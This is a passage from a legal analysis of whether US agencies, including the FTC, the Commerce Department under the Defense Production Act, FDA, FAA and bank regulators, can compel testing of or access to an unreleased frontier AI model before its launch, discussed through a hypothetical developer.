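The Commission would reply that evidence only has to be relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice, and that a developer is already training and running the model. The 2026 incidents make this reply much stronger because some of the models that broke into other people's systems were unreleased. If the Commission could point to a similar incident, a court applying *Morton Salt* would probably side with it. The example developer has had no known incident, so the Commission would first have to name a practice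 it suspected. It might investigate one of the developer's existing products and ask about the new model in that inquiry.

### Could the Commission demand the weights?

A 6(b) order can require only reports and written answers. Under *Morton Salt*, the Commission probably cannot use one to demand a model's weights, because the weights are the product itself rather than a report about it.

A civil investigative demand is a better tool. Congress added "tangible things" to the statute in 1994, so an investigator looking into dangerous cars could presumably now demand a car. The definition of documentary material is also loose, since it "includes" any record, tabulation or "other document". A model's weights might qualify because they are a large file of numbers, and lawyers routinely treat computer files as documents. If a judge disagreed, the Commission could argue that the drive holding the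 file is a tangible thing.

The developer would answer that a reader can learn what a company did from the listed items, such as books, memoranda and charts, but can learn nothing from weights without running them on expensive hardware. It would argue that a hosted model isn't tangible in the ordinary sense, because customers buy a service. It would also say that copying the weights, its most valuable secret, onto a government system is an unreasonable burden, especially if investigators could learn what they needed from its test records.

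The Commission seems to have the stronger argument about the statute's wording, but the developer seems to have the stronger argument about burden. No court appears to have ruled on either point for a frontier model. The Commission might offer to have its staff query the model at the developer's offices as a compromise, but section 57b-1, which requires companies to produce things and answer questions, has no provision for letting officials operate a company's systems.

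Even if the Commission obtained a model's weights, it would have trouble getting them tested. Its custodian can make tangible things available to the Commission's own officers and employees, and the main exceptions for sharing confidential material are for law enforcement. CAISI has the relevant experience but does not enforce any law, so the Commission might have to bring in its own testers and buy or rent the computers they need.

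### Could it make a developer run a test?

Companies often have to create new information to answer a Commission demand, which gives the Commission its best argument for requiring tests. In the chatbot study, companies had to calculate the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of daily chat sessions per user, figures that perhaps nobody there had calculated before. Section 6(b) lets the Commission demand "such information as it may require" about a company's business and choose the form of the report. A developer can put 500 questions to its model and count the dangerous answers in an afternoon, and the Commission could argue that this is no different from running a query on a database.

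This argument has some merit for a very simple test, but it is much less convincing for the testing governments want, in which specialists spend weeks trying to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. The company only had to count chat sessions that had already happened, whereas the results of a red-teaming exercise don't exist until people design and carry it out, and they depend on how skilled those people are.

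The wording of section 57b-1 also suggests that it covers information a company already has. A company answering written questions must certify that it has submitted all the required information in its "possession, custody, control, or knowledge". A developer that has never tested whether its model can design a virus can truthfully swear that it doesn't know.

When Congress authorized EPA to order tests of chemicals, it also addressed how companies would run the tests and who would pay for them. The Federal Trade Commission Act has no similar provisions for reports or investigative demands. A court would probably conclude that Congress gave the Commission power to obtain information from companies, but not to order research at their expense.

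### Safety claims need evidence first

The Commission has an indirect route to testing through advertising law. A company that makes an objective claim about its product must have a reasonable basis for it before publishing the claim. The Commission developed this rule, known as the substantiation doctrine, in a 1972 decision about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. If the company had no adequate evidence at the time, the claim is deceptive even if later tests show it was true.

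How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim, the harm it would cause if false, the cost of obtaining the evidence and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. If a company says that "tests prove" something, it must have those tests.

In 2025 the Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. The resulting order bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

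For a frontier developer, the effect would depend on how specific its claims were. "We care deeply about safety" is too vague to test. "Our model will not help anyone build a biological weapon" is an objective claim, and the developer would need a lot of evidence for it because the consequences would be terrible if it were wrong. Experts disagree on how much testing would be enough. If NIST published a good method, the Commission could cite it as evidence of what a careful company does, which would give the voluntary standard some legal force.

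A developer can avoid all this by saying nothing about safety, which is an awkward incentive, but staying silent is becoming harder. State laws require developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the companies that signed the White House accord in September publicly accepted its list of controls and audits. The Commission has long treated a broken public promise as deceptive if it was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. It could try that argument against a signatory that never hired the outside evaluator.

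### Rite Aid and orders that require testing

The Commission can impose duties, including testing, on a company that has already acted unfairly or deceptively. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system often picked out the wrong person, and employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers. In December 2023 Rite Aid settled the Commission's charges.

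The Commission alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test the technology's accuracy before using it. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the alleged failures also included not taking reasonable steps to train employees and not assessing whether mistakes would fall more heavily on customers of a particular race or gender.

Under the settlement, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC, it also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Before deploying another automated biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their voices, it must set up a program to identify and control the risks. The program must include written assessments of how the system has been tested and how often it makes mistakes. Rite Aid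 must stop using any such system if it can't control the risks, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation, a corporation*.

An order like this would require a frontier developer to assess each new model before release and hold back any model whose risks it could not control. This is the closest the Commission's powers come to compulsory pre-deployment testing. The Commission's data-security orders already routinely require companies to hire independent assessors.

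But Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020, more than three years before the settlement, and it agreed to the terms. A case could take much longer if the developer fought it. If the Commission uses its own hearing process, the hearing cannot begin until 30 days after the complaint, which is enough time for the example developer to launch. Appeals can then take years.

The terms of an order must also be reasonably related to the violation. If a developer misled customers about how it stored their conversations, the Commission would struggle to justify an order to test for biological weapons. A court may also reject vague terms. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a "reasonable" data-security program without specifying what the company had to do. An order to test models "adequately" could fail for the same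 reason, so the Commission would have to describe the tests or cite a standard that did.

### Is it unfair to release an untested model?

If a developer has made no claims, the Commission can't charge it with making deceptive ones and would have to show that the developer acted unfairly. Under section 45(n) of title 15, which Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

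If a model helped criminals shut down hospital networks, the injury would be substantial, and patients could do nothing to avoid it, since they may never have heard of the model. The criminals' involvement wouldn't necessarily protect the developer. In a 2015 case about hackers who broke into Wyndham's hotel computers, a federal appeals court held that a company can be liable for harm it could have foreseen, even if hackers caused it.

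The benefits depend on which practice the Commission calls unfair. If the practice is releasing the model, the benefits include everything that honest customers do with it, and they might well outweigh the injury. If the practice is releasing the model without testing it, the benefits are only the money and the few weeks the developer saved. The Commission would naturally choose the second description, as it did when it criticised Rite Aid for deploying a system without checking its accuracy.

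The Commission would still have to show that injury is at least likely, which would be difficult because a test might be the only way to find out. EPA, by contrast, can order a test because a chemical "may" present an unreasonable risk. In the Rite Aid case, people had already been harmed when the Commission brought its case. For an unreleased model, it would need other evidence, such as a serious incident during training, results from a very similar model, or internal documents in which the developer's staff predicted harm. The Commission could obtain such documents through an investigative demand.

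The Commission can ask a federal court for an injunction without waiting for its own hearing process when it has reason to believe that a company is violating the Act or "is about to violate" it. The example developer has set a release date, so an unlawful release would be imminent enough to qualify. But the Commission would have to persuade a judge quickly that the release itself was probably unlawful. A refusal to let the government test the model would not prove that, because the developer may have tested it thoroughly on its own.

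The Commission's recent decisions also make an unfairness case against a general-purpose model less likely. Rytr sold an AI writing tool whose uses included generating customer reviews. In 2024 the Commission alleged that the tool produced detailed reviews unrelated to anything the user had experienced, and it obtained an order barring Rytr from offering a review-generating service. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chair, dissented. In December 2025, after the President's AI Action Plan had called for a review of orders that unduly burden AI innovation, the Commission reopened the case and set the order aside. It concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of the Act and that the potential for misuse alone did not make a tool unlawful.

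By that reasoning, releasing a model that could help a hacker is not unfair in itself. But according to Curi, Ferguson has since echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, and he co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force. He could hold both views if he thinks a known danger differs from a possible misuse. A later Commission could return to the 2024 approach.

### The example developer, before and after it advertises

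The example developer has said nothing about safety. The Commission can still use a 6(b) order to demand information about its unreleased model, because that power covers a company's business and practices and requires no suspicion. A civil investigative demand would require a suspected violation. The Commission can't use either one to order a test, except perhaps a trivial one. It can demand existing test results and arguably the model's weights, though its claim to the weights is untried. It can't delay the release while it waits for answers, and an injunction would require evidence of likely harm that it doesn't have. If the developer refuses to answer, the Commission can punish it, but slowly and mostly through the courts.

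Suppose that the developer's website promises that the model "is safe and cannot be used to attack computer networks". The Commission now has a present practice to investigate, even though the model is unreleased. It can demand the evidence behind the promise. If the developer has none, it has already broken the law, and running a good test later won't cure the violation. The model also becomes more clearly relevant, since the quickest way to check the claim is to test the model, which strengthens the Commission's case for access.

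The developer can still delete the safety claim and release the model on schedule. A court would find it much easier to prohibit an unsupported claim than a product. The Commission also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement. It would first have to obtain an order, which might require tests before any future safety claim. Each later violation of that order could cost the developer more than $50,000.

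## The Defense Production Act's power to demand reports

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President demand information from companies for national defense. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission, the President doesn't need to show a connection to how a company treats consumers. Two of the Act's three surviving parts cover priority for government contracts and money for production, and neither includes a power to require testing. The third, Title VII, is mostly definitions and administrative provisions, but it includes section 705, the power to demand information that the Biden administration used to make AI developers report their safety tests.

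### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4555) lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The President can require a company to write reports and keep records, can take sworn testimony, and can inspect the company's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". The power covers "any person", so the company need not be a defense contractor or have done anything wrong. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department.

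The information must be necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the Act, though the section leaves that judgment to the President. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Act defines national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Before making a demand, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition would be easy to meet for the example developer, which has refused every test. A developer that had already shared its model with CAISI could argue that the government already had adequate data.

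Anyone who wilfully refuses a demand for reports can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but an executive may take the risk of prison more seriously. Prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was wilful, which could be hard if the company's lawyers had advised in good faith that the demand was unlawful. A House bill would raise the maximum fine to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

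The government can also go to court without prosecuting anyone. If a company ignores a subpoena, a judge can order it to testify or produce documents and punish it for contempt if it still refuses. More broadly, Section 706 lets the President seek a court order enforcing any provision of the Act against someone who has violated it or "is about to".

If a company asks for confidential treatment, the section also bars officials from disclosing its information unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

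### An expiry date of December 11

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950 and let it lapse as recently as October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that the annual defense bill then moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026.

A stopgap spending law extended the Act again, to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the part of the package that renewed expiring programs. President Trump signed the law on September 2, and it also funds the government until December 11, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In late November, lawmakers still had to pass full-year funding or another stopgap by that deadline, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*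 (2026).

Section 705 is therefore in force in early December 2026. If the example developer finished its model on December 5, the Act would expire on day 6 of the 30 days before release unless Congress renewed it.

It isn't clear that a lapse would end the power to demand information. By its own wording, section 705 applies while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the U.S. Code marks section 705 as a provision that terminates under the Act's expiry clause, and a company that received a demand during a lapse would surely point this out. A company that violated the Act before it expired would be in a weaker position, because section 706 preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over those violations.

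### President Biden's reporting order

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) computing operations. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

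Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training from interference, who held the model's weights, how they kept those weights secure, and how the model had performed in red-teaming. The order mentioned the Defense Production Act without naming a section. The Institute for Law & AI identifies section 705 as the main source of authority, partly because the order used that section's terms, "information, reports, or records". Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, also called the exercise a survey, the usual form for a section 705 demand.

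The companies were to start reporting in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Commerce Department social media posts from January 29 indicate that the requirement was in effect by then. The public learned very little about what the companies handed over. In July 2024, the Institute found that the department had released no further details about the requirement and had not yet proposed a rule.

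The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024. Developers above a computing threshold would have had to report every quarter on any training under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, including any about red-teaming results. President Trump rescinded the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule since, and a proposed rule is not legally binding.

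The rescission didn't change section 705 or the 2012 delegation, so the Commerce Department could probably send the example developer a similar questionnaire without a new executive order. It also wouldn't have to keep the old threshold of 10^26 operations, which a very capable model could fall below if it were trained efficiently.

### What a developer with no test results would have owed

In 2024, a company that had trained a model above the threshold without red-teaming it would still have had to report its training plans and security measures to the government. On red-teaming, it would have had to state truthfully that it had no results.

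The order only required companies to report, although Ball and Frazier describe it as requiring AI model testing. Until NIST had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or with finding software flaws. Once the guidance existed, they were to report results from testing based on it. A government lawyer might have argued that this implied a duty to run NIST's tests, but that reading seems strained because the order never told companies to run them and NIST had no power to require it.

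Admitting that nobody had tested the model would have been embarrassing, and officials could then have used a subpoena to find out who decided to skip the tests and why. That might have been enough pressure on a large company with a reputation to protect, but a company that didn't care could have sent its one-sentence answer and released the model.

The most promising basis in section 705 for a rule ordering the tests themselves is probably its language on records. The President can require a company to keep records as well as hand them over, so a rule could make every developer log each safety test, the model version used and the result. The FTC can't impose a duty like that with a 6(b) order. But the rule would cover only tests a developer chose to run, so a developer could comply without running any.

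The other argument, also available to the FTC, is that "information" includes information nobody has produced yet. The Commerce Department can use its surveys to make companies add up figures and estimate future production. But section 705, like the FTC's statute, has no provisions on test methods or who pays for testing.

### Reading section 705 broadly or narrowly

Ball and Frazier doubt that the Act could support compulsory vetting. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help the government administer the Act. They see the power to demand information as a way to find weak points in supply chains before a war or similar emergency. They think a President would struggle to connect vetting a model to a specific, ongoing defense effort or a concern about the industrial base. They conclude that forcing a company to disclose its model "does not fit neatly" into any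 of the Act's powers.

The Institute for Law & AI reads section 705 more broadly, and thinks it could in theory justify a wide range of government efforts to track AI hardware and model development. Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the legality of President Biden's order, and some of them argued that the Act is about production and can't be used to impose restrictions. The Institute finds that argument legally dubious. The argument is weak against a reporting requirement, because a company that files a report can still produce whatever it likes.

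The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The Institute mainly discusses whether the government can find out who is training which models and what their tests showed, while Ball and Frazier discuss whether it can make a company hand over the model. Section 705 may well allow the government to demand that information but not the model itself.

The wording of Section 705 favors the Institute on reporting. The section doesn't require a specific, ongoing defense effort, and since 2003 it has expressly covered general studies of industry. The government could reasonably want to know whether American companies can supply models that are reliable and hard to hijack, because the armed forces may come to depend on them. The Commerce Department made roughly this argument for its 2024 proposal. The broad definition of national defense also helps justify reports on models that are good at breaking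 into power companies' networks.

The Institute has its own doubts. The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, and it last assessed the AI sector in 1994. In a typical example from November 2026, Commerce and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in defense production, according to Newsroom America. President Biden's order was unusual in demanding reports indefinitely. The Institute also cites President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on business owners and workers.

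Neither point seems very damaging. Congress authorized industry studies eleven years after President Bush's remark and did not limit them to wartime. Under *Morton Salt*, an agency keeps a power even if it has not used it. However, no court appears to have ruled on the AI reporting duty before it ended. If officials used the same reasoning to claim a general power over model safety, a judge might be less receptive, and the major questions doctrine would become a serious obstacle.

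### Is a model "property" that officials can inspect?

The best textual argument for access to a model rests on the Act's power to inspect "premises or property", which has no equivalent among the FTC's information-gathering powers. A model's weights are property in the ordinary sense that a company owns and can sell them. They are also trade secrets, which the Supreme Court treated as constitutionally protected property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

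The developer would reply that the wording dates from 1950, when Congress was presumably thinking of factories, machines and stockpiles. Courts often interpret a word in a list by the words around it, and "property" comes straight after "premises". This argument is fair but probably not decisive, because Congress chose a very general word, and a file that a company keeps in a data center isn't so different from the records that the section also covers.

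The word "inspection" is a bigger problem for the government, because officials would have to run the model to learn anything useful from its weights. A factory inspector can presumably watch a machine at work and perhaps ask the operator to switch it on. By analogy, officials might visit the developer's offices and ask the model questions. Three weeks of red-teaming is much harder to describe as an inspection, especially if the officials also want the developer to remove the safeguards first.

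Section 705 mentions only inspection, and Congress has treated inspecting and testing as different activities elsewhere. For example, the law on building collapses separately authorizes NIST's teams to inspect records and to test pieces of the building.

Taking away a copy of the weights would raise another difficulty. Under section 705, a company can insist that its books, records and other documents stay where it usually keeps them if it gives the government a certified copy or agrees with the government on what they contain. This works for paper records, but it wouldn't help a developer whose main worry is a copy leaving the building, unless officials accepted an agreed description of the model instead.

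If the developer refused to let inspectors in, the government would probably have to go to a judge. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business that turns them away. The subpoena provision covers only testimony and documents, so it wouldn't get inspectors in. The government could ask for an enforcement order under section 706, but it would first have to persuade the court that section 705 allowed the inspection.

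Ball and Frazier are probably right about compulsory vetting. Their conclusion is less certain for a short demonstration on the company's own computers, which the words "inspection" and "property" could plausibly cover.

### The example developer's questionnaire

Suppose the Commerce Department sends the example developer a section 705 questionnaire on the first day of its 30-day countdown. The power covers the unreleased model because section 705 doesn't distinguish between products on the market and products in development. The department should present the questionnaire as part of a defined study of the AI industry's ability to support national defense, because one justified only by concern about safety would be easier to challenge.

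The department can demand the results of tests the developer has already run, along with its training and security plans, and can make employees testify about them. It can't order the developer to run tests. It arguably has a right to see the model demonstrated, but probably has no right to test it thoroughly or take the weights.

Refusing to answer a section 705 demand could be a crime, which makes the demand more threatening than a 6(b) order from the FTC. It could also be faster, because section 705 sets no minimum time for a reply. The department could ask for answers within ten days and go to court the next day if the developer hadn't replied. A judge could then order the developer to answer. But releasing a model doesn't violate the Act, so the judge would have no basis in section 706 for delaying the launch, even if the answers showed that nobody had tested the model.

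## Regulators that approve or inspect particular products and industries

Some federal regulators can keep a product off the market until somebody has tested it, which the Commerce Department can't do with a questionnaire. Makers of medical devices, aircraft, phones and children's toys all face a version of this rule, and general-purpose models can be built into any of these products. But Congress gave each regulator one kind of product or service to oversee, and the wording of each statute excludes a model that a company sells on its own.

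### Medical devices and the word "intended"

FDA reviews new drugs and many medical devices before sale. Under section 321(h) of title 21, software can count as a device if it is "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease, as FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* sets out. Because the definition depends on the software's purpose rather than its abilities, a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus isn't a device unless its maker offers it for medical use.

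In its guidance for software makers, FDA defines intended use as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. "Objective" means that FDA judges intent from evidence, including what the company says, how it designed the product and how it distributes it. A company can't escape review by printing "not a medical device" on a website that advertises cancer diagnosis. But FDA would struggle to treat a general assistant as a device merely because its maker knows that many people ask it about their symptoms.

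FDA's requirements for selling a medical device depend on the device's risk. Most low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. For a moderate-risk device, the company usually has to notify FDA at least 90 days before marketing it and show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. If no such device exists, the company can request a review called De Novo classification. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence.

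In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device. One exemption covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps a doctor decide what to do. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four criteria that this software must meet. It can't analyze medical images or certain other medical signals. It must work with medical information and give its recommendations to a health care professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

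The same model can fall on either side of these lines. When the example developer first sells its model as a general assistant, FDA has no authority over it, even if a customer pastes in blood test results. OpenAI seems to have relied on this with ChatGPT Health. Innolitics, a consultancy, argues in its guide *Is my software a medical device?* that OpenAI avoided a regulatory submission by carefully limiting its claims about the product, though Innolitics suspects the political climate helped.

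A year later the developer sells the same weights to hospitals as a tool that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The exemption doesn't cover tools that analyze medical images, so the developer needs FDA's permission before the first sale. If the developer instead offers doctors written suggestions based on a patient's notes, the tool may qualify for the exemption, provided that doctors can check the reasoning. That condition may be hard for a language model to meet, because it can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) advises makers of opaque language models to keep expecting FDA to oversee their products as medical devices. A version that gave diagnoses directly to patients would also fail to qualify, because the exemption covers only advice to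 professionals.

FDA's review of the X-ray tool would be narrow. Under FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), which covers products with both medical and other functions, reviewers assess the medical function and consider the others only as far as they affect it. They would want to know how often the tool misses pneumonia, but would have no reason to find out whether the same model weights could be used to attack a power company.

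FDA has recently kept to this approach, addressing AI in products that have a medical purpose. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what companies should submit about AI-enabled devices, and that November its outside advisers discussed mental-health chatbots, using a hypothetical product for treating depression as an example.

On January 6, 2026, FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software and on low-risk wellness products. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the changes as a way to cut regulation and promote AI innovation, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that neither document specifically mentions AI. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the software guidance keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. According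 to KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), that guidance barely covers consumer health chatbots and doesn't directly address how language models should meet its transparency requirements.

According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026), Makary has also announced that FDA is developing a new regulatory framework for AI. The framework could change how FDA reviews medical AI, but the agency can't classify a general assistant as a device without evidence of a medical purpose or a new act of Congress.

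### Aircraft and cars

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can compel testing about as directly as EPA can. When a company applies to certify a new design of aircraft, engine or propeller, section 44704 of title 49 requires the FAA to run the tests it considers necessary for safety or have the applicant run them. The FAA issues a certificate only if it finds that the design meets its standards, and nobody may fly a civil aircraft without an airworthiness certificate.

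If a manufacturer built a language model into a cockpit, the FAA would examine it as part of the aircraft. The agency asks for more evidence about software whose failure would be more serious. For the most critical functions, engineers normally have to trace every piece of code to a written requirement and show that it does nothing unexpected. Nobody can yet do that for the billions of learned numbers in a frontier model, so a manufacturer would probably keep the model out of the flight controls. As the applicant, the manufacturer would have to give the FAA the evidence. The manufacturer might demand test results from the model's developer, but only under their contract.

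The statute also covers "appliances", defined to include equipment "capable of being used" in operating or controlling an aircraft in flight. A lawyer would have to stretch those words to cover a model that can fly a plane, because the definition's examples are parachutes, communication equipment and other mechanisms attached to the aircraft, and a model on a distant server is unlike any of them.

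Even this kind of approval depends heavily on what the manufacturer discloses. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA certified the design without fully understanding its flight-control software.

Congress chose a weaker system for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for features such as brakes and airbags, and each carmaker certifies that its vehicles comply. NHTSA doesn't approve a car before sale. It buys and tests some cars once they are on the market, investigates complaints, and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

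A carmaker could therefore put the example developer's model into a dashboard assistant without sending NHTSA any tests of the model. The law covers any "system, part, or component" of a vehicle, so NHTSA could act if the assistant turned off the headlights at night. But the car would already be on the road, and the remedy would probably be a software update for that car. The developer could keep selling the same model to everyone else.

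### Toys, radios and the word "article"

The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees thousands of household products, and Congress requires some of them to be tested before sale. Since 2008, a company selling a children's product covered by a children's safety rule has had to submit samples to an independent laboratory accepted by the commission, then certify, based on the tests, that the product complies. A children's product is one designed or intended primarily for children aged 12 or younger.

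A hosted general-purpose model seems to fall outside the definition of a consumer product in section 2052 of title 15. The definition covers an "article" that a company makes or distributes for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere, and customers of a hosted model receive only answers over the internet. Software on a disc might be a closer case.

A talking teddy bear that runs on the same model is clearly an article, and the toy company would have to send it to a laboratory to be checked for hazards such as lead in the paint and small parts a child could swallow. No children's safety rule covers what the bear says, so it could pass every test and still tell a child where to find the kitchen knives. The Commission could recall the bear if its conversations created a substantial risk of injury, but it would first need evidence of that risk.

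The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also controls entry to the market for devices that emit enough radio energy to interfere with communications. Section 302a of title 47 lets the FCC regulate these devices and bars companies from selling any that break its rules. Before selling a new phone, the maker must have an accredited laboratory test it and must obtain certification. For much ordinary computer equipment, the supplier can test the product and declare that it complies.

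The servers that run a frontier model emit some radio energy, so they have to stay within the FCC's limits, but measuring those emissions reveals nothing about what the model can do. In 2021 Congress told the FCC to stop authorizing equipment from Huawei and certain other companies that the government considers a security threat. This shows that an approval system built for one purpose can serve another, but the change required a new law, and that law still deals with equipment.

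### Banks and the firms that work for them

Bank regulators don't approve technology before sale, but they can examine outside companies' work for banks, a power that most product regulators lack. When a bank contracts out certain services, its regulator can examine their performance "to the same extent" as if the bank had done the work on its own premises, under 12 U.S.C. § 1867(c), which comes from the Bank Service Company Act of 1962.

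The Bank Service Company Act applies only to "services authorized under this chapter", which include sorting checks, posting interest and other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical or similar functions. Regulators have interpreted the Act's notification requirement to cover data processing and internet and mobile banking, according to the American Bankers Association's *Bank Service Company Act*. A model that reconciles a bank's accounts or scores its loan applications fairly clearly performs a service of this kind, but it is less clear whether a model that helps the bank's press office write speeches does.

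The regulators have a decent argument for access when a developer sells the first kind of service. Examiners can ask how a bank tested a model that it runs itself, so they could ask a developer the same thing about a model it runs for the bank. They might also want to see the model working. The Act lets the agencies issue orders necessary to carry it out, and a regulator might use such an order to require tests of the service. No court appears to have decided whether that would be lawful.

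Heidi Richards, who managed the Federal Reserve's supervision of bank technology in the late 1990s, is skeptical that the Act could do this much. In *Time to Admit the Limits of the Bank Service Company Act*, she writes that examiners have inspected more than two hundred technology vendors. Some vendors objected, but as far as she knows nobody formally tested the objection. Regulators used the Act in 2021 to make service providers report computer-security incidents. They have taken only a few public enforcement actions, all of them written agreements, such as one in 1999 with the payments company First Data over preparations for the year 2000. Richards doubts that regulators could impose fines or cease-and-desist orders on a vendor as they can on a bank.

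The Federal Reserve's examination of Amazon is probably the best precedent for examining a frontier developer. In April 2019 Fed examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia, in what *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* calls the first formal examination of a cloud provider. They looked at its backup systems and resilience. Amazon let them read some documents on its laptops but not take anything away, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulators Inspected Amazon Cloud Unit When Capital One Breach Was Underway* (2019). When the examiners later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how the Fed would store and use them and who would have access, Banking Dive reports. A developer protecting its model weights would presumably be at least as cautious.

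In May 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that bank regulators were considering how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos (Roland, 2026, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos AI, Bowman says*). By October three top regulators were questioning banks about advanced models, including whether the banks used Chinese technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Those questions went to banks that use the models, and there is no public sign that examiners have inspected a frontier developer under the Act. That doesn't prove much, because, as Richards notes, neither banks nor vendors may disclose these examinations.

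An examination also differs from a test before release. Examiners traditionally check whether a vendor can recover from a breakdown and keep out intruders, not what its product could help an attacker do. The examination report goes to the vendor's client banks, and a 2023 audit that Richards cites found that one regulator took up to six months to distribute its reports. The Act gives a bank 30 days to notify its regulator after it signs a contract or the service starts, whichever comes first, and by then the model is usually on the market.

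If banks already bought an earlier model from the same developer, a regulator might ask how the developer tests an unreleased replacement before switching the banks to it. The regulator could at most protect the banks, perhaps by telling them to stay on the old version. Section 1867(c) would not let it delay the public launch.

Banks themselves can also demand evidence from developers. Guidance that regulators proposed in September would leave banks liable for what their service providers do in regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the proposal is not binding and is open for comment until December 16. A bank worried about liability might refuse to buy a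 model without seeing its test results.

In practice the biggest vendors can often refuse to cooperate with banks. *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups, proposes that banks report uncooperative vendors to regulators, who could then decide which companies to examine. The groups acknowledge doubts about which vendors the Act covers, but they think many of the obstacles are matters of priority. They add that only a few companies supply the underlying AI models, so examining them wouldn't require many inspectors.

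The federal regulator for credit unions can't examine technology providers, and Congress had not acted on a recommendation to change that as of February 2025, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

### Nuclear weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls information, whatever product contains it. Lawyers call data about the design of nuclear weapons "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model that produces instructions for a nuclear bomb may be illegally communicating this data.

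It is a crime to communicate the data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction against anyone who "is about to" break the law. In 1979 the government obtained a preliminary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had pieced the article together from interviews and public material. The government dropped the case later that year after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the injunction.

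The Energy Department might use the same argument against an unreleased model. Zhang and Henderson say that a model whose weights anyone can download might itself be secret if it contains the data, while the developer of a hosted model can filter its answers. The developer in the example hosts its model, so the government would probably have to show that forbidden answers could get past the filters.

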